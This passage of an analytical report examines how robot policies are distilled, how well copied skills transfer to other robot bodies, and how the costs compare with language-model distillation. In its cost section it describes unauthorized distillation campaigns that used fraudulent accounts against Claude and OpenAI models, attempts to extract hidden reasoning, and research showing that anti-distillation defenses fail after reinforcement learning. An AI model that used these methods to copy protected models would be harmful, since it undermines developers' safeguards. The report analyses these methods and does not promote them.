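On a real ALOHA robot, the student succeeded in 82 percent of 200 trials and Seer in 65 percent. A version that skipped the alignment stage reached 79 percent, only six fewer successes than the student. That version also used Seer's decoder, so it wasn't independent of the teacher, but copying hidden states evidently contributed little here. The gain more likely came from the larger model itself. On CALVIN, however, the student completed the first instruction more often than Seer (92.5 percent against 88.4) but completed all five far less often (38.2 against 62.1).

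In *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA*, which uses no teacher actions, the teacher is an 8-billion-parameter component of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, a world model, meaning a model trained to predict how a scene will change. Using a world model to control a robot is slow, and one such system takes about three seconds per decision. The researchers instead ran the teacher over the training images once and stored its hidden states. A student with 0.8 billion parameters then learned from

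loss = flow-matching loss on demonstrations + 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity).

The cosine similarity is 1 when the student's image features, after a small network converts them, point in the same direction as the teacher's. The finished student takes 32 milliseconds per decision, whether or not it was trained with the extra term.

On real robots, the distilled student moved fruit and eggs into containers in 60 of 90 trials, compared with 51 for an identical student trained without the teacher and 65 for a policy five times as large. It did better than the identical student on all three tasks, but a lead of nine trials could be chance. The experiments also don't show whether predicting the future is what makes a model a good teacher. Two other world models also helped as teachers, but the researchers didn't try an ordinary vision-language model, and the component they took from Cosmos 3 is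 itself built like one.

Here the student gained a better way of interpreting images from distillation. It learned to handle eggs from people who demonstrated the task by remote control. Someone with a suitable world model can therefore improve a robot policy this way without access to any other robot policy.

### Simulated scores and real trials

Several of these results come from benchmarks with little room for improvement. The world-model student's LIBERO average rose from 95.3 to 97.9 percent, and Dong and colleagues' student reached 97.3 percent, but at least eight other published policies also average above 97. On RoboCasa, a harder set of simulated humanoid tasks, the world-model student improved from 48.2 to 50.5 percent, but that gain is hard to interpret because the same policy's score can shift by several points when the simulation runs on a different type of GPU.

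The work of Xu, Jiang and Dong and their colleagues includes trials on real robots, as does the world-model study. Ni and colleagues, VLA-AD and *Humanoid Horizon* report tests only in simulation. In *Humanoid Horizon*, the teacher completed 78 to 80 percent of two-object tasks and its camera-based students about 75 percent.

The evidence for compression is therefore the weakest. None of the real-robot studies in this group shrank a large VLA by copying its actions. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues' experiments, where a quarter-size student came fairly close to its teacher's performance on the pens but not on the dishcloth. VLA-AD's student is much smaller than that, and nobody has shown that it can control a real arm.

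### How students outperform their teachers

A student that only imitates can outperform its teacher if its training data leaves out the teacher's mistakes. VLA-AD's student trained only on successful episodes, and it outscored its teacher π0.5 even without the descriptions. It also copied less of the noise from its other teacher, OpenVLA, which sometimes commanded the gripper to open and close again within a frame or two. OpenVLA did this 27 times in one episode, while the student did it once when given the same images. But success on that group of tasks rose only from 62 to 62.5 percent.

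A better starting network can help more. OpenVLA had been pretrained on 970,000 robot episodes before Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it, which probably explains why it could handle objects that the specialists handled poorly. Dong and colleagues' student also began with far more knowledge of images and language than Seer had.

The student can also keep learning after it has copied what it can. Choi and colleagues also trained their student with rewards, and they built a symmetry into its network so that rotating the scene by 90 degrees rotates the student's horizontal movement with it. The student copied only the teacher's height, wrist rotation and gripper commands, and learned the horizontal movement by trial and error. Training put less weight on imitation as the student's reward approached 105 percent of the teacher's average. In simulation, the student outperformed a fine-tuned OpenVLA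 on both tasks tested, while a conventional student that copied every part of the action did not. The two students differed in both architecture and training, so this comparison doesn't show which change mattered most.

All of this extra ability took work or resources to produce. Xu and colleagues had to train each specialist on a real robot, with a reward function and people stepping in to help, before they could record its behavior. Dong and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations for their real-robot tasks and relied on an expensive pretrained model. VLA-AD's filtering needed a way to tell which episodes had succeeded, which is easy in a simulator but takes more work in a real kitchen.

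But the person distilling a policy doesn't have to pay for all of it. Most of the pretrained models in these experiments could be downloaded, so their developers had already paid the largest cost. A small group can combine one organization's vision-language model with another's robot policy and produce a better policy than the one it copied. The group still has to supply robot data for its own tasks and a way to judge success.

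## Does a copied skill work on a different robot?

A policy trained on one type of arm usually fails on another, and even a new gripper or a moved camera can stop it working. Since early 2026, a few models have controlled real arms they never trained on, but they succeed in only about half to two thirds of attempts at fairly simple tasks. Walking skills transfer more easily than skills for handling objects.

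### Why an action belongs to one body

A robot policy outputs a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the joints, links, motors and controller of the robot that receives them, whereas a language model's text means the same thing on every computer that can run the model. The policy's inputs also depend on the robot's body, because the policy learned to relate images to movements with the cameras in particular places.

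Many developers remove part of the problem by having the policy output movements of the hand instead of joint angles. A command such as "forward 5 centimetres" makes sense for any arm that can reach that far. But *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) found that VLAs that worked this way still did little or nothing useful on new robots.

### Moving a cup grasp to another arm

Suppose someone has a policy that picks up a cup with a Franka arm and wants to use it on an OpenYAM, a much lighter arm with a fine-tipped gripper. The reach and stiffness figures below come from *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

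| | Franka | OpenYAM | What the move requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints | 7 | 6 | Remap the joint angles |
| Cameras | Positions known to the policy from training | New positions | Measure them, and convert or retrain |
| Joint stiffness | 3,500 | 30 | Recalibrate the targets or the controller |
| Reach | 1.21 m | 0.76 m | Relearn how to approach distant objects |
| Gripper | The one used in training | Fine tips | Relearn where and how to grasp |

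Remapping is mostly geometry. A program computes where the Franka's joint angles would put its hand, then looks for OpenYAM joint angles that put the new hand in the same place. If the cup is a metre away, no OpenYAM angles will reach it. The two systems must also use the same conventions. Robot datasets usually count forward, left and up as positive, but Zha and colleagues found that public datasets describe rotations inconsistently and had to convert them to one format. Without this conversion, the hand may tilt the wrong way.

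Calibration needs measurements on the actual robot. If the stiffness values are in the usual newton-metres per radian, applying 2 newton-metres of torque requires a target position about 0.0006 radians beyond the Franka joint's current position, but 0.07 radians beyond the OpenYAM's. Half a metre from the joint, those offsets are about 0.3 millimetres and 3 centimetres. Timing also differs between robots. π0.7 predicts 50 actions at a time, which take one second on most of Physical Intelligence's robots but two and a half seconds on its UR5e arms, because those run at 20 actions per second.

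A different arm may need a different grasp, and no formula converts a good grasp for one arm into a good grasp for another. Fan and colleagues saw this with the Lite6, an arm with a short reach. Their policy picked up close objects from above, but at the edge of the Lite6's reach it approached from the side, with the gripper only about 20 degrees from the table. An OpenYAM could still reach the same spot from above. A policy can learn such differences from data on the new arm, or from data on enough other arms to generalize to the new one.

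### Walking with a thousand bodies

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from a distillation experiment. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, trained a separate expert for each body by reinforcement learning, then distilled the experts into one student by behavior cloning. The student receives a description of every joint and its motor as part of its input and outputs one action per joint, so the same network can control robots with different numbers of joints.

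After training on 817 of these bodies, the student policy could make two real robots walk, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the H1 humanoid, though it had trained on neither. When the researchers reduced the range of motion in one of the Go2's knees by 20 percent, the robot walked with a stable limp.

Training on more robot bodies helped more than adding data on a few. Using all of the training bodies instead of 5 percent of them could double the reward on unfamiliar robots of the same class. The improvement leveled off at around 100 bodies for robots with four or six legs, but continued up to the largest number tested for humanoids.

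Training the experts took about five days on 160 GPUs, and training the student took a week on one faster GPU. Distillation therefore used less than 1 percent of the total GPU-days. Someone who obtained the experts could produce the general walking policy with very little compute.

Walking suits this approach because the policy needs no camera and the task, moving at a commanded speed, is the same for every robot body. A policy for handling objects must also determine what to grasp and how the robot's particular hand can grasp it.

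### Handling objects with an unfamiliar arm

Work on general manipulation policies grew rapidly in 2023 with Open X-Embodiment, a Google DeepMind project that pooled recordings from many institutions' robots. Jayaraj notes that training on data from several robots improved results in some settings. But the collection covers only a few dozen types of robot, according to Zha and colleagues, and to add another, someone must have that robot and record data with it.

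Zha and colleagues tested whether models trained on such data could control arms that weren't in it. They used a YAM arm, a Kinova arm and a Franka with a different gripper and wrist camera from those in the training data. Each robot had two tasks, with 20 attempts per task. The publicly released VLAs they tried, including π0.5, failed every attempt, even on the modified Franka. Their own model, LAP-3B, had an average success rate of just over 50 percent.

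LAP-3B's language model learns to describe each movement in words, such as "move forward 5 cm", and a separate action network produces the motion. The best comparison model with the same architecture and data represented actions more conventionally and did about 30 percentage points worse. So the way a model represents actions matters, as well as the number of robots in its data.

Fan and colleagues instead generated the missing robots with software that designed random arms and rejected the roughly 99.6 percent that collided with themselves or couldn't grasp anything. A motion planner then made the remaining arms pick up objects, put them down, and open and close things in simulation. This produced 2,740 hours of successful episodes from about 800,000 arms.

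The policy, OmniAct, learned from these episodes. It receives the images, the instruction, and the position and axis of every joint relative to each camera. A user must therefore know the arm's geometry and the camera positions, but doesn't have to record any demonstrations.

In 2,000 simulated episodes with unfamiliar arms and scenes, OmniAct succeeded 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for the Franka. OmniAct's success rate was 26.8 percentage points lower when it was trained on an eighth as many arms. The team then tested several policies on two real arms, with the task of picking up an object and placing it somewhere else.

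| Policy | Relevant training | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | Simulated arms, neither of these two | 14/20 | 13/20 |
| Policy without the body description | Same simulated arms | 11/20 | 0/20 |
| MolmoAct2 | A separate version for each arm | 14/20 | 7/20 |
| π0.5 | Franka | 13/20 | Failed or unsafe every time |
| LAP-3B | Franka and other arms | 8/20 | 0/20 |

OmniAct's lead over MolmoAct2 on the OpenYAM could be luck, but OmniAct at least matched a specialist without any data from that arm. The body description seems to have been essential on that arm, though it added only about 5 points in simulation. By Fan and colleagues' measure, the OpenYAM is more unusual than about 99 percent of the generated arms, so the description may matter most for arms unlike those in training, but one arm is too few to be sure.

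LAP-3B's 20 failures in a row show how fragile this kind of transfer is. Fan and colleagues cite a 30 percent success rate for the model on the closely related YAM arm. At that rate, the chance of 20 straight failures would be less than one in a thousand. The gripper, the cameras or the object positions must have made the difference, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Both teams tested their competitors' models themselves, and independent rankings don't yet show how well models transfer to new robots. Jayaraj reports that NVIDIA says its GR00T N2 ranks first on two benchmarks, MolmoSpaces and RoboArena. But Fan and colleagues ran MolmoSpaces with a Franka arm, which appears in many VLAs' training data, so a high score in that setup doesn't show that a model can control an unfamiliar robot.

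A policy trained with one robot hand has trouble with another partly because the wrist camera sees the hand in every image. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) uses the robot's known shape to mask the hand in those images. A vision-language-action model trained with a single two-fingered gripper could then control another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand without new data. For multi-fingered hands, *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces a shared representation of their movements, which lets a policy use one hand for a task it learned with another.

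### A new skill for a familiar robot

Transfer works better when the model has already trained on the robot and only the skill is new. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with two UR5e arms. Its training data included these arms doing other tasks, but all the laundry-folding data came from other robots, mostly a pair of much lighter arms. π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for ten expert operators who had also never folded shirts with the UR5e arms.

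People using the light arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger UR5e arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth vertically instead, which suits those arms better. Performance improved further when another model generated images of what the next stage should look like on the UR5e arms.

A policy still does worse on a new combination of robot and task. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 succeeds 60 to 80 percent of the time on tasks or combinations it hasn't seen, compared with over 90 percent on many familiar tasks. They suggest that people could demonstrate skills on cheap, light arms and transfer them to heavy industrial ones, where recording demonstrations is harder and more expensive.

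Copying a policy's skill doesn't automatically copy its ability to work on other robots. Recordings of one robot folding shirts contain actions for that robot only. Using the skill on a different robot requires either a student that has already learned from many kinds of robot or a teacher that can demonstrate the skill on many kinds. Copying the teacher's internal states avoids part of the problem, because teacher and student don't have to share an action format, but the student in *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* still needed demonstrations on its own robot.

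### How much data a new robot needs

When a policy doesn't work immediately on a new robot, engineers fine-tune it on demonstrations from that robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a model that adapts to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training. If each example lasts half a minute, that is less than two hours of recorded movement, plus the time to reset the scene between attempts. The work this saves depends on how reliable the robot is afterwards.

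Zha and colleagues fine-tuned LAP-3B to hang a roll of tape on a rack with a YAM arm. With 20 demonstrations, it got about halfway through the task on average, and the comparison models needed roughly two and a half times as many to match it. So a small amount of data can teach a robot part of a precise task without making it reliable.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a commercial service in which customers upload data from their own robots, and the company fine-tunes its models and runs them on its servers. One customer, Almond, had a two-armed robot removing rough edges from metal parts after four days of work with the service. Companies publicize their successes, so four days may not be typical. Customers also repeat the familiar cycle of recording demonstrations, training, testing and recording more where the robot fails for each application.

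### Variation between units and drift after installation

Even two robots of the same model can differ enough to matter, as Xue and colleagues found with the cameras on the Unitree G1. If a camera points one degree away from where the policy expects, an object 60 centimetres away appears about a centimetre out of place.

A single robot can also respond differently to mirror-image commands. Jayaraj describes a small four-legged robot that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its feet when turning left. Its legs carried the body's weight differently in the two turns.

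A robot and its surroundings keep changing after installation, which Jayaraj calls site drift. Grippers become more or less flexible, customers move the fixtures that hold parts, and dirt builds up over weeks. When a robot starts failing, technicians compare the arm's pose, motor current and fixture position in the last successful cycle with those in the failed one. They may find that the policy still produces the same actions as when the robot passed its acceptance test.

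A description of the robot's body, like the one OmniAct uses, doesn't solve this problem permanently, because parts wear and the body has to be measured again. A language model's weights continue to produce the same text without this upkeep.

### Will body-specific work remain the main cost?

Jayaraj thinks the hard part will still be getting a policy to work on an installed robot and keeping it working. Physical Intelligence argues that large general models already greatly reduce the data and effort needed for new tasks and robots. It also expects its models to keep improving as more customers use them.

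Human video is a large part of the case for optimism because robot data is scarce. Jayaraj cites an estimate by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners that about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data exist worldwide. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person human video, over three times as much. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published work on how skills begin to transfer from human video to robots as models grow.

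*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tested the effect of such video on DreamZero, a model that predicts both future images and actions. On unfamiliar tasks, a two-armed AgiBot robot completed an average of 38.3 percent of the task. After the model also trained on video of people doing those tasks, with no recorded actions, the average was 54.3 percent. With video of a different robot instead, it was 55.4 percent. The human-video figure has a standard error of about 10 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

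A model can learn from video of people what to do with a cup, but not how to move an unfamiliar arm. In Fan and colleagues' tests, DreamZero succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts on the Franka arm, more than any other policy, but was unusable on the OpenYAM. There is stronger evidence that training on many different robot bodies helps a model control new arms, and those bodies are easy to create in simulation.

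General-purpose models may offer another way to control unfamiliar robots. Fan and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control unfamiliar simulated arms, and it succeeded in 41 percent of episodes, compared with OmniAct's 65 percent on the same types of task. With twice as many steps, it reached 55 percent. The test had only about 70 episodes, but GPT-6 Astra did far better on these arms than π0.5, a dedicated robot policy.

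Getting a first working policy onto a new arm is clearly becoming easier. Jayaraj's argument is mainly about what comes afterwards, so this doesn't refute it. OmniAct failed in 7 of 20 attempts on the OpenYAM, and few factories would accept a robot that fails about a third of the time. None of these experiments measured the work needed to make a policy reliable enough for a customer, or to keep it reliable for months. Fan and colleagues also leave two-armed robots and humanoids to future work, so their results may not extend to the machines where body-specific work is hardest.

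A useful test would use ten types of robot, chosen by someone other than the model's developer and installed at working sites. The operators would record how many hours of skilled work each robot needed to reach, say, 99 percent success and stay there for six months. They would then repeat the test with the next generation of models. A sharp fall in hours would mean that large models were removing the need for work specific to each robot's body, but Jayaraj would be right if the hours barely changed while benchmark scores rose.

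## What does it cost, compared with distilling a language model?

Distilling a robot policy in a good simulator can take a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, while the largest known campaigns to distill language models would have cost millions of dollars at ordinary prices. But those campaigns collected examples of reasoning, coding and tool use that can improve a model on any suitable computer. A distilled robot policy usually has one skill, or a few dozen, on one type of body. Outside the simulator, people's time becomes the main expense, and engineers must repeat much of the work for each new robot.

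No study measures the costs of distilling robot policies and language models on the same scale, so any comparison has to combine results from separate experiments with assumed prices. Only large differences between such estimates are meaningful.

### The price of 16 million exchanges

According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. MiniMax held over 13 million, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic argues that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but gives no figure for either.

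Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the amount of text involved in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, which comes to 150 to 400 billion tokens. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the bill would be

- 150,000 million tokens × $15 = $2.25 million
- 400,000 million tokens × $15 = $6 million.

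This calculation uses one price for every token, although sellers usually charge less for the text a customer sends than for the text the model writes. The companies may also have paid less than the standard price. According to a joint advisory by three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

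A useful dataset can be far smaller. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller models with about 800,000 examples. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that these examples total roughly 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes to Epoch AI a higher estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's fine-tuning data, which would cost $96,000.

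CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses that estimate to argue that even a third of the tokens taken from Claude would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". The actual ratio is between 8 and 21. An even three-way split is also misleading, because MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's share was 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than either estimate for R1.

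Besides buying tokens, the developer has to get prompts, filter the data and train the model further. Lambert writes that getting the prompts is often the hardest part today, and that some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, so even $6 million of tokens would be a small part of the total.

### How much distilled data helps

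The US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, and say it greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

CNAS's main argument is that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake by using distillation if it were not worthwhile. But if the tokens cost only a few million dollars, buying them makes sense even if they help only a little. CNAS also cites Chinese researchers who describe a reliance on shortcuts, and notes that China has few companies that sell expert training data. A direct test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and CNAS acknowledges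 that outsiders have neither the data nor the money for this.

Some details in the agencies' account are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after DeepSeek had released R1.

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less than it used to. It helps most at the start of training, especially when a model enters a new field, and is followed by a long period of reinforcement learning in which the model has to learn mainly from its own attempts. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers. The agencies say that Moonshot AI trained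 its Kimi K3 model on significant data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks the dates make any effect unlikely. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also calls the benefit "oversold", but accepts that distilled data is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic sells the models that others copy, and Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an open model trained partly on data from other models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This counts against Lambert's view of teachers, since MiniMax evidently valued the newest one.

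The closest thing to a measurement comes from Epoch AI, which looked at how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match a student distilled from R1. The ordinary model would need at least a hundred times as much on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but only several times as much on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This gap suggests that results on a single benchmark can greatly exaggerate the general benefit of distillation.

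Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3 outscored the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so a factor of six is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Epoch AI concludes that the evidence weakly supports a several-fold saving in computing. It doubts that this would make up for a tenfold disadvantage, which is roughly what the Chinese companies face. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined.

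Even if Lambert is right that most of the final performance comes from reinforcement learning, a few million dollars of tokens could still be a bargain if they cut costs several-fold.

### Reinforcement learning can repair poor data

Companies try to make their models' outputs less useful for training other models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these defenses still work when the copier continues training with reinforcement learning. Earlier tests stopped right after distillation.

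One defense, called antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's answers so that a student learns less from them, but it also makes the teacher worse. Javaheri and colleagues tested three settings, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. All three harmed the students at first. After reinforcement learning, though, the students from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and few customers would pay for a model weakened that much.

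A more common defense is to hide the model's full reasoning and show only a summary. Javaheri and colleagues gave such summaries, along with the final answers, to a weak, freely available model, which wrote out plausible reasoning in full. After reinforcement learning, a student trained on these reconstructions had improved about as much as one trained on the original reasoning.

Poor data can be enough because reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on. If a student solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

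1 − 0.98⁶⁴ = 73 percent.

Training can then make the successful approach more likely. The DoorMan students described earlier improved in the same way. A language model can practise mathematics on a server, but a robot policy has to practise in a good simulator or on a real robot.

These results may not extend to every skill. Javaheri and colleagues used mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and the students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarizes a result from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* that is less favorable to copiers. In coding and defensive security, students given exact reasoning did better than students given summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning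 and O’Shei mentions no attempt to expand the summaries first.

A language model's exact reasoning is also becoming harder to get. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract it succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. People clearly want it, since OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in July 2026 and targeted this hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

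### Assumed prices for robot work

Someone who distills a robot policy also needs a teacher, queries to it and computing. On top of these come time in a simulator or on a robot, adaptation to a particular body, and physical testing. Prices vary by country and supplier, so the estimates below use round assumptions:

- $2 an hour for a mid-range data-center GPU, and $3 for a more powerful one
- $30 an hour for a person to operate the robot or reset the scene
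- $30,000 for an arm with its cameras and computer, which lasts 6,000 hours and so costs $5 an hour
- one minute for each attempt and one minute to reset the scene afterwards.

A robot with an operator then costs $35 an hour, and each attempt costs about $1.17, the same as a human demonstration by remote control. Wages make up six sevenths of the hourly cost, so having one person look after several robots would save far more than using a cheaper robot.

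### 150 GPU-hours in a simulator

Distilling a robot policy can be cheap. Marangola and colleagues distilled a peg-insertion policy in 150 GPU-hours, including the teacher's training, which would cost $300 at $2 per GPU-hour. Four GPUs could finish the run in about a day and a half. Running it three times, as the team did, would cost $900.

Testing on the real arm was also quick. The team tried each of the three resulting policies five times, picked the best one and ran it 20 or 30 more times. The distilled peg-insertion policy succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, at 1.13 successes per minute of motion, so the arm moved for about six minutes. Including the selection trials and assuming a minute per reset, the whole test would take less than an hour and cost about $30.

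Adapting the simulator to the arm required more skill. The team measured where the wrist camera sat relative to the robot and copied its position and optics into the simulator. They then sent the real arm oscillating commands and recorded how each joint moved. A search program replayed the commands in simulation and adjusted the stiffness, damping, friction and inertia of the simulated joints until they moved like the real ones. If this took an engineer one day at an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $800, more than twice as much as the computing.

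The $300 also covers only the final run. Before that, someone had to build the simulated task, write the reward and discard the versions that failed. One month of an engineer's time would cost about $16,000 at the same rate, and VIRAL describes months of engineering in simulation for a single skill.

For the same $300, direct reinforcement learning produced a policy that worked far better on the real arm than the distilled one. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone also beat distillation alone for language models in almost every case. They got the best results by combining the two, but nobody has yet tried that on the peg task.

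### 15,360 attempts on one robot

Ni and colleagues used far more practice, 15,360 simulated attempts over 80 rounds, to merge their three specialists. They ran this on either four powerful GPUs or eight somewhat older ones. A week-long run on the four would cost about $2,000.

On a single physical robot, 15,360 one-minute attempts would take 256 hours, and resets would double that to 512. This is nearly 13 weeks of full-time work and would cost about $18,000. The student also started from about 19,400 demonstrations. Recording those by remote control would take another 647 hours and cost about $23,000, more than the distillation itself.

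Both estimates are probably low. The student failed many of its early attempts. A failure in a simulator costs nothing extra, but a real robot may knock things onto the floor or damage its gripper. The tasks also come from three simulated worlds, which a real laboratory would have to build.

The method is also hard to speed up. Each round starts with the newly updated student, so the copier can't collect all the attempts in advance or buy old recordings. Including resets, a round takes about six and a half hours on one robot, so 80 rounds take 80 working days. Ten robots would cut each round to under 40 minutes, but they would cost $300,000.

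Querying the teacher would cost very little by comparison. If each attempt has 300 actions and the student requires a new chunk after every five, the teacher would generate about 920,000 chunks. π0.5 takes 274 milliseconds per chunk on a data-center GPU, so the teacher would run for 70 hours and cost about $210. This estimate applies only to someone who has the teacher's weights.

### A cheaper run on a real arm

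A physical run can be much smaller if the teacher is good and the task is narrow. For the pens task, Lu and colleagues needed 100 human demonstrations and 90 further episodes with the teacher's help. At $1.17 each, the demonstrations would cost about $117 and the episodes about $105. The teacher was π0.5, which anyone can download.

The distilled student outperformed a version pretrained on more than 200,000 robot episodes, which would cost about $230,000 to record. Most of the money had gone into pretraining π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had already paid for.

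The table compares this run with the language-model campaigns and with the peg task.

| Item | Language model, purchased outputs | Peg task, distilled in simulation | Pens task, distilled on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Someone else's | Trained as part of the run | Downloaded, then fine-tuned |
| Queries | $60,000 to $6 million | Included in computing | Included in computing |
| Simulator or robot time | None | Included in computing | About $220, with demonstrations |
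| Computing | Fine-tuning, then extensive reinforcement learning | About $300 | Fine-tuning the teacher and training the student |
| Adaptation to the body | None | Perhaps $800 | Included in the demonstrations |
| Physical testing | None | About $30 | About $30 |
| Robot | None | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Excluding the price of the robot, both robot runs cost less than the smallest language dataset. The goals weren't comparable, though, because the language-model companies were trying to improve broad abilities at the level of the world's best models, while the robots learned to insert a peg and to put pens in a cup.

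### Data and time

A single robot attempt would cost three to eight times as much as an exchange with Claude, a smaller gap than one might expect. On the assumptions above, the exchange would cost 15 to 38 cents and the robot attempt about $1.17. If one person could look after five robots, the attempt would cost about 37 cents and the difference could disappear.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. One robot running continuously would need about 61 years to make sixteen million attempts, including resets. Finishing in three months would take roughly 250 robots working day and night, which would cost more than $7 million to buy. Someone copying a language model can go faster by opening more accounts, and Anthropic found a single proxy network running more than 20,000 at once. As Lambert points out, access to a model over a network is also pay-as-you-go, so a small company doesn't have to make a large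 investment first.

A simulator removes much of this obstacle. DRIFT ran 1,024 copies of the scene at once during training, and VIRAL ran 32,768. The remaining limit is whether the simulator is realistic enough for the skill to work on a real robot.

### Performance kept by the student

Distilled robot policies don't clearly keep less of their teachers' performance than distilled language models do. The scores below come from different tests, including AIME, a mathematics competition, so only the general pattern is comparable.

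| Student | Test | Teacher's score | Student's score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 32 billion parameters | AIME | 79.8 | 72.6 | 91% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion parameters | AIME | 79.8 | 28.9 | 36% |
| Merged robot policy, same size as each specialist | LIBERO, simulated | 98.0 | 75.7 | 77% |
| Merged robot policy, same size as each specialist | CALVIN, simulated | 86.8 | 72.9 | 84% |
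| Robot policy, same design as teacher | Dishcloth, real arm | 87.5 | 77.8 | 89% |
| Robot policy, about a quarter of the size | Dishcloth, real arm | 87.5 | 40.3 | 46% |

The language students all learned from R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. In both fields, a student close to its teacher's size keeps most of the performance, and a much smaller one can lose more than half. The loss also depends on the test. On the easier MATH problems, the smallest language student kept 86 percent of R1's score.

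A robot policy can lose the most performance after distillation, when it moves from the simulator to a real robot. The distilled peg policy lost about 70 percent of its success rate in that move. Distilled language models can also perform worse in use than expected, and Epoch AI warns that they may suit particular benchmarks better than general work. But they are both trained and used on text, so they go through no change like the one from simulated to real cameras and motors.

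### Work repeated for each robot

Robot distillation costs about as much as language-model distillation, or less, when the simulator is good, the student will run on the same type of body, and the copier already has the teacher. The walking experiment with about a thousand simulated bodies comes close to meeting these conditions. Training its experts on 160 GPUs for five days would cost about $38,000, while distilling them into one student would cost about $500. Making a downloaded π0.5 faster would cost less than $40.

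Distilling a robot policy costs more when the simulator models the skill badly, because the robot then has to practice on real hardware. A new robot body may also require new demonstrations, and someone who has neither the teacher's weights nor permission to query it may have to train a teacher first. Someone distilling a language model can often buy the queries and doesn't need to adapt the student to a body.

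Testing reliability adds another cost, which grows with the number of robots. A policy has to succeed about 300 times in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. With resets, this takes 10 hours and costs $350. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 straight successes, which require 100 hours and $3,500. If differences between units and sites mean that every robot needs its own test, a company with 1,000 robots would spend $3.5 million testing a single skill to the one-in-1,000 standard. That is within the range estimated for the cost of all the tokens taken from Claude. Installing a distilled language model on another thousand computers requires no such test.

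## Can someone copy a robot policy without its owner's consent?

Anyone who obtains a policy's weights can copy it exactly, and customers receive those weights with any robot that runs its policy on board. Copying a policy from its outputs is harder. Researchers have done it for small simulated problems, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a successful copy of a modern general-purpose robot policy made this way without the owner's help. Current protections can keep weights secret or reveal that a policy has been resold, but they do little to stop someone from training a new policy on the outputs they can observe.

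### Weights on the robot

Someone who has a policy's weights can copy it without distillation. Some developers publish their weights, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5, so theft matters only for policies that developers keep private.

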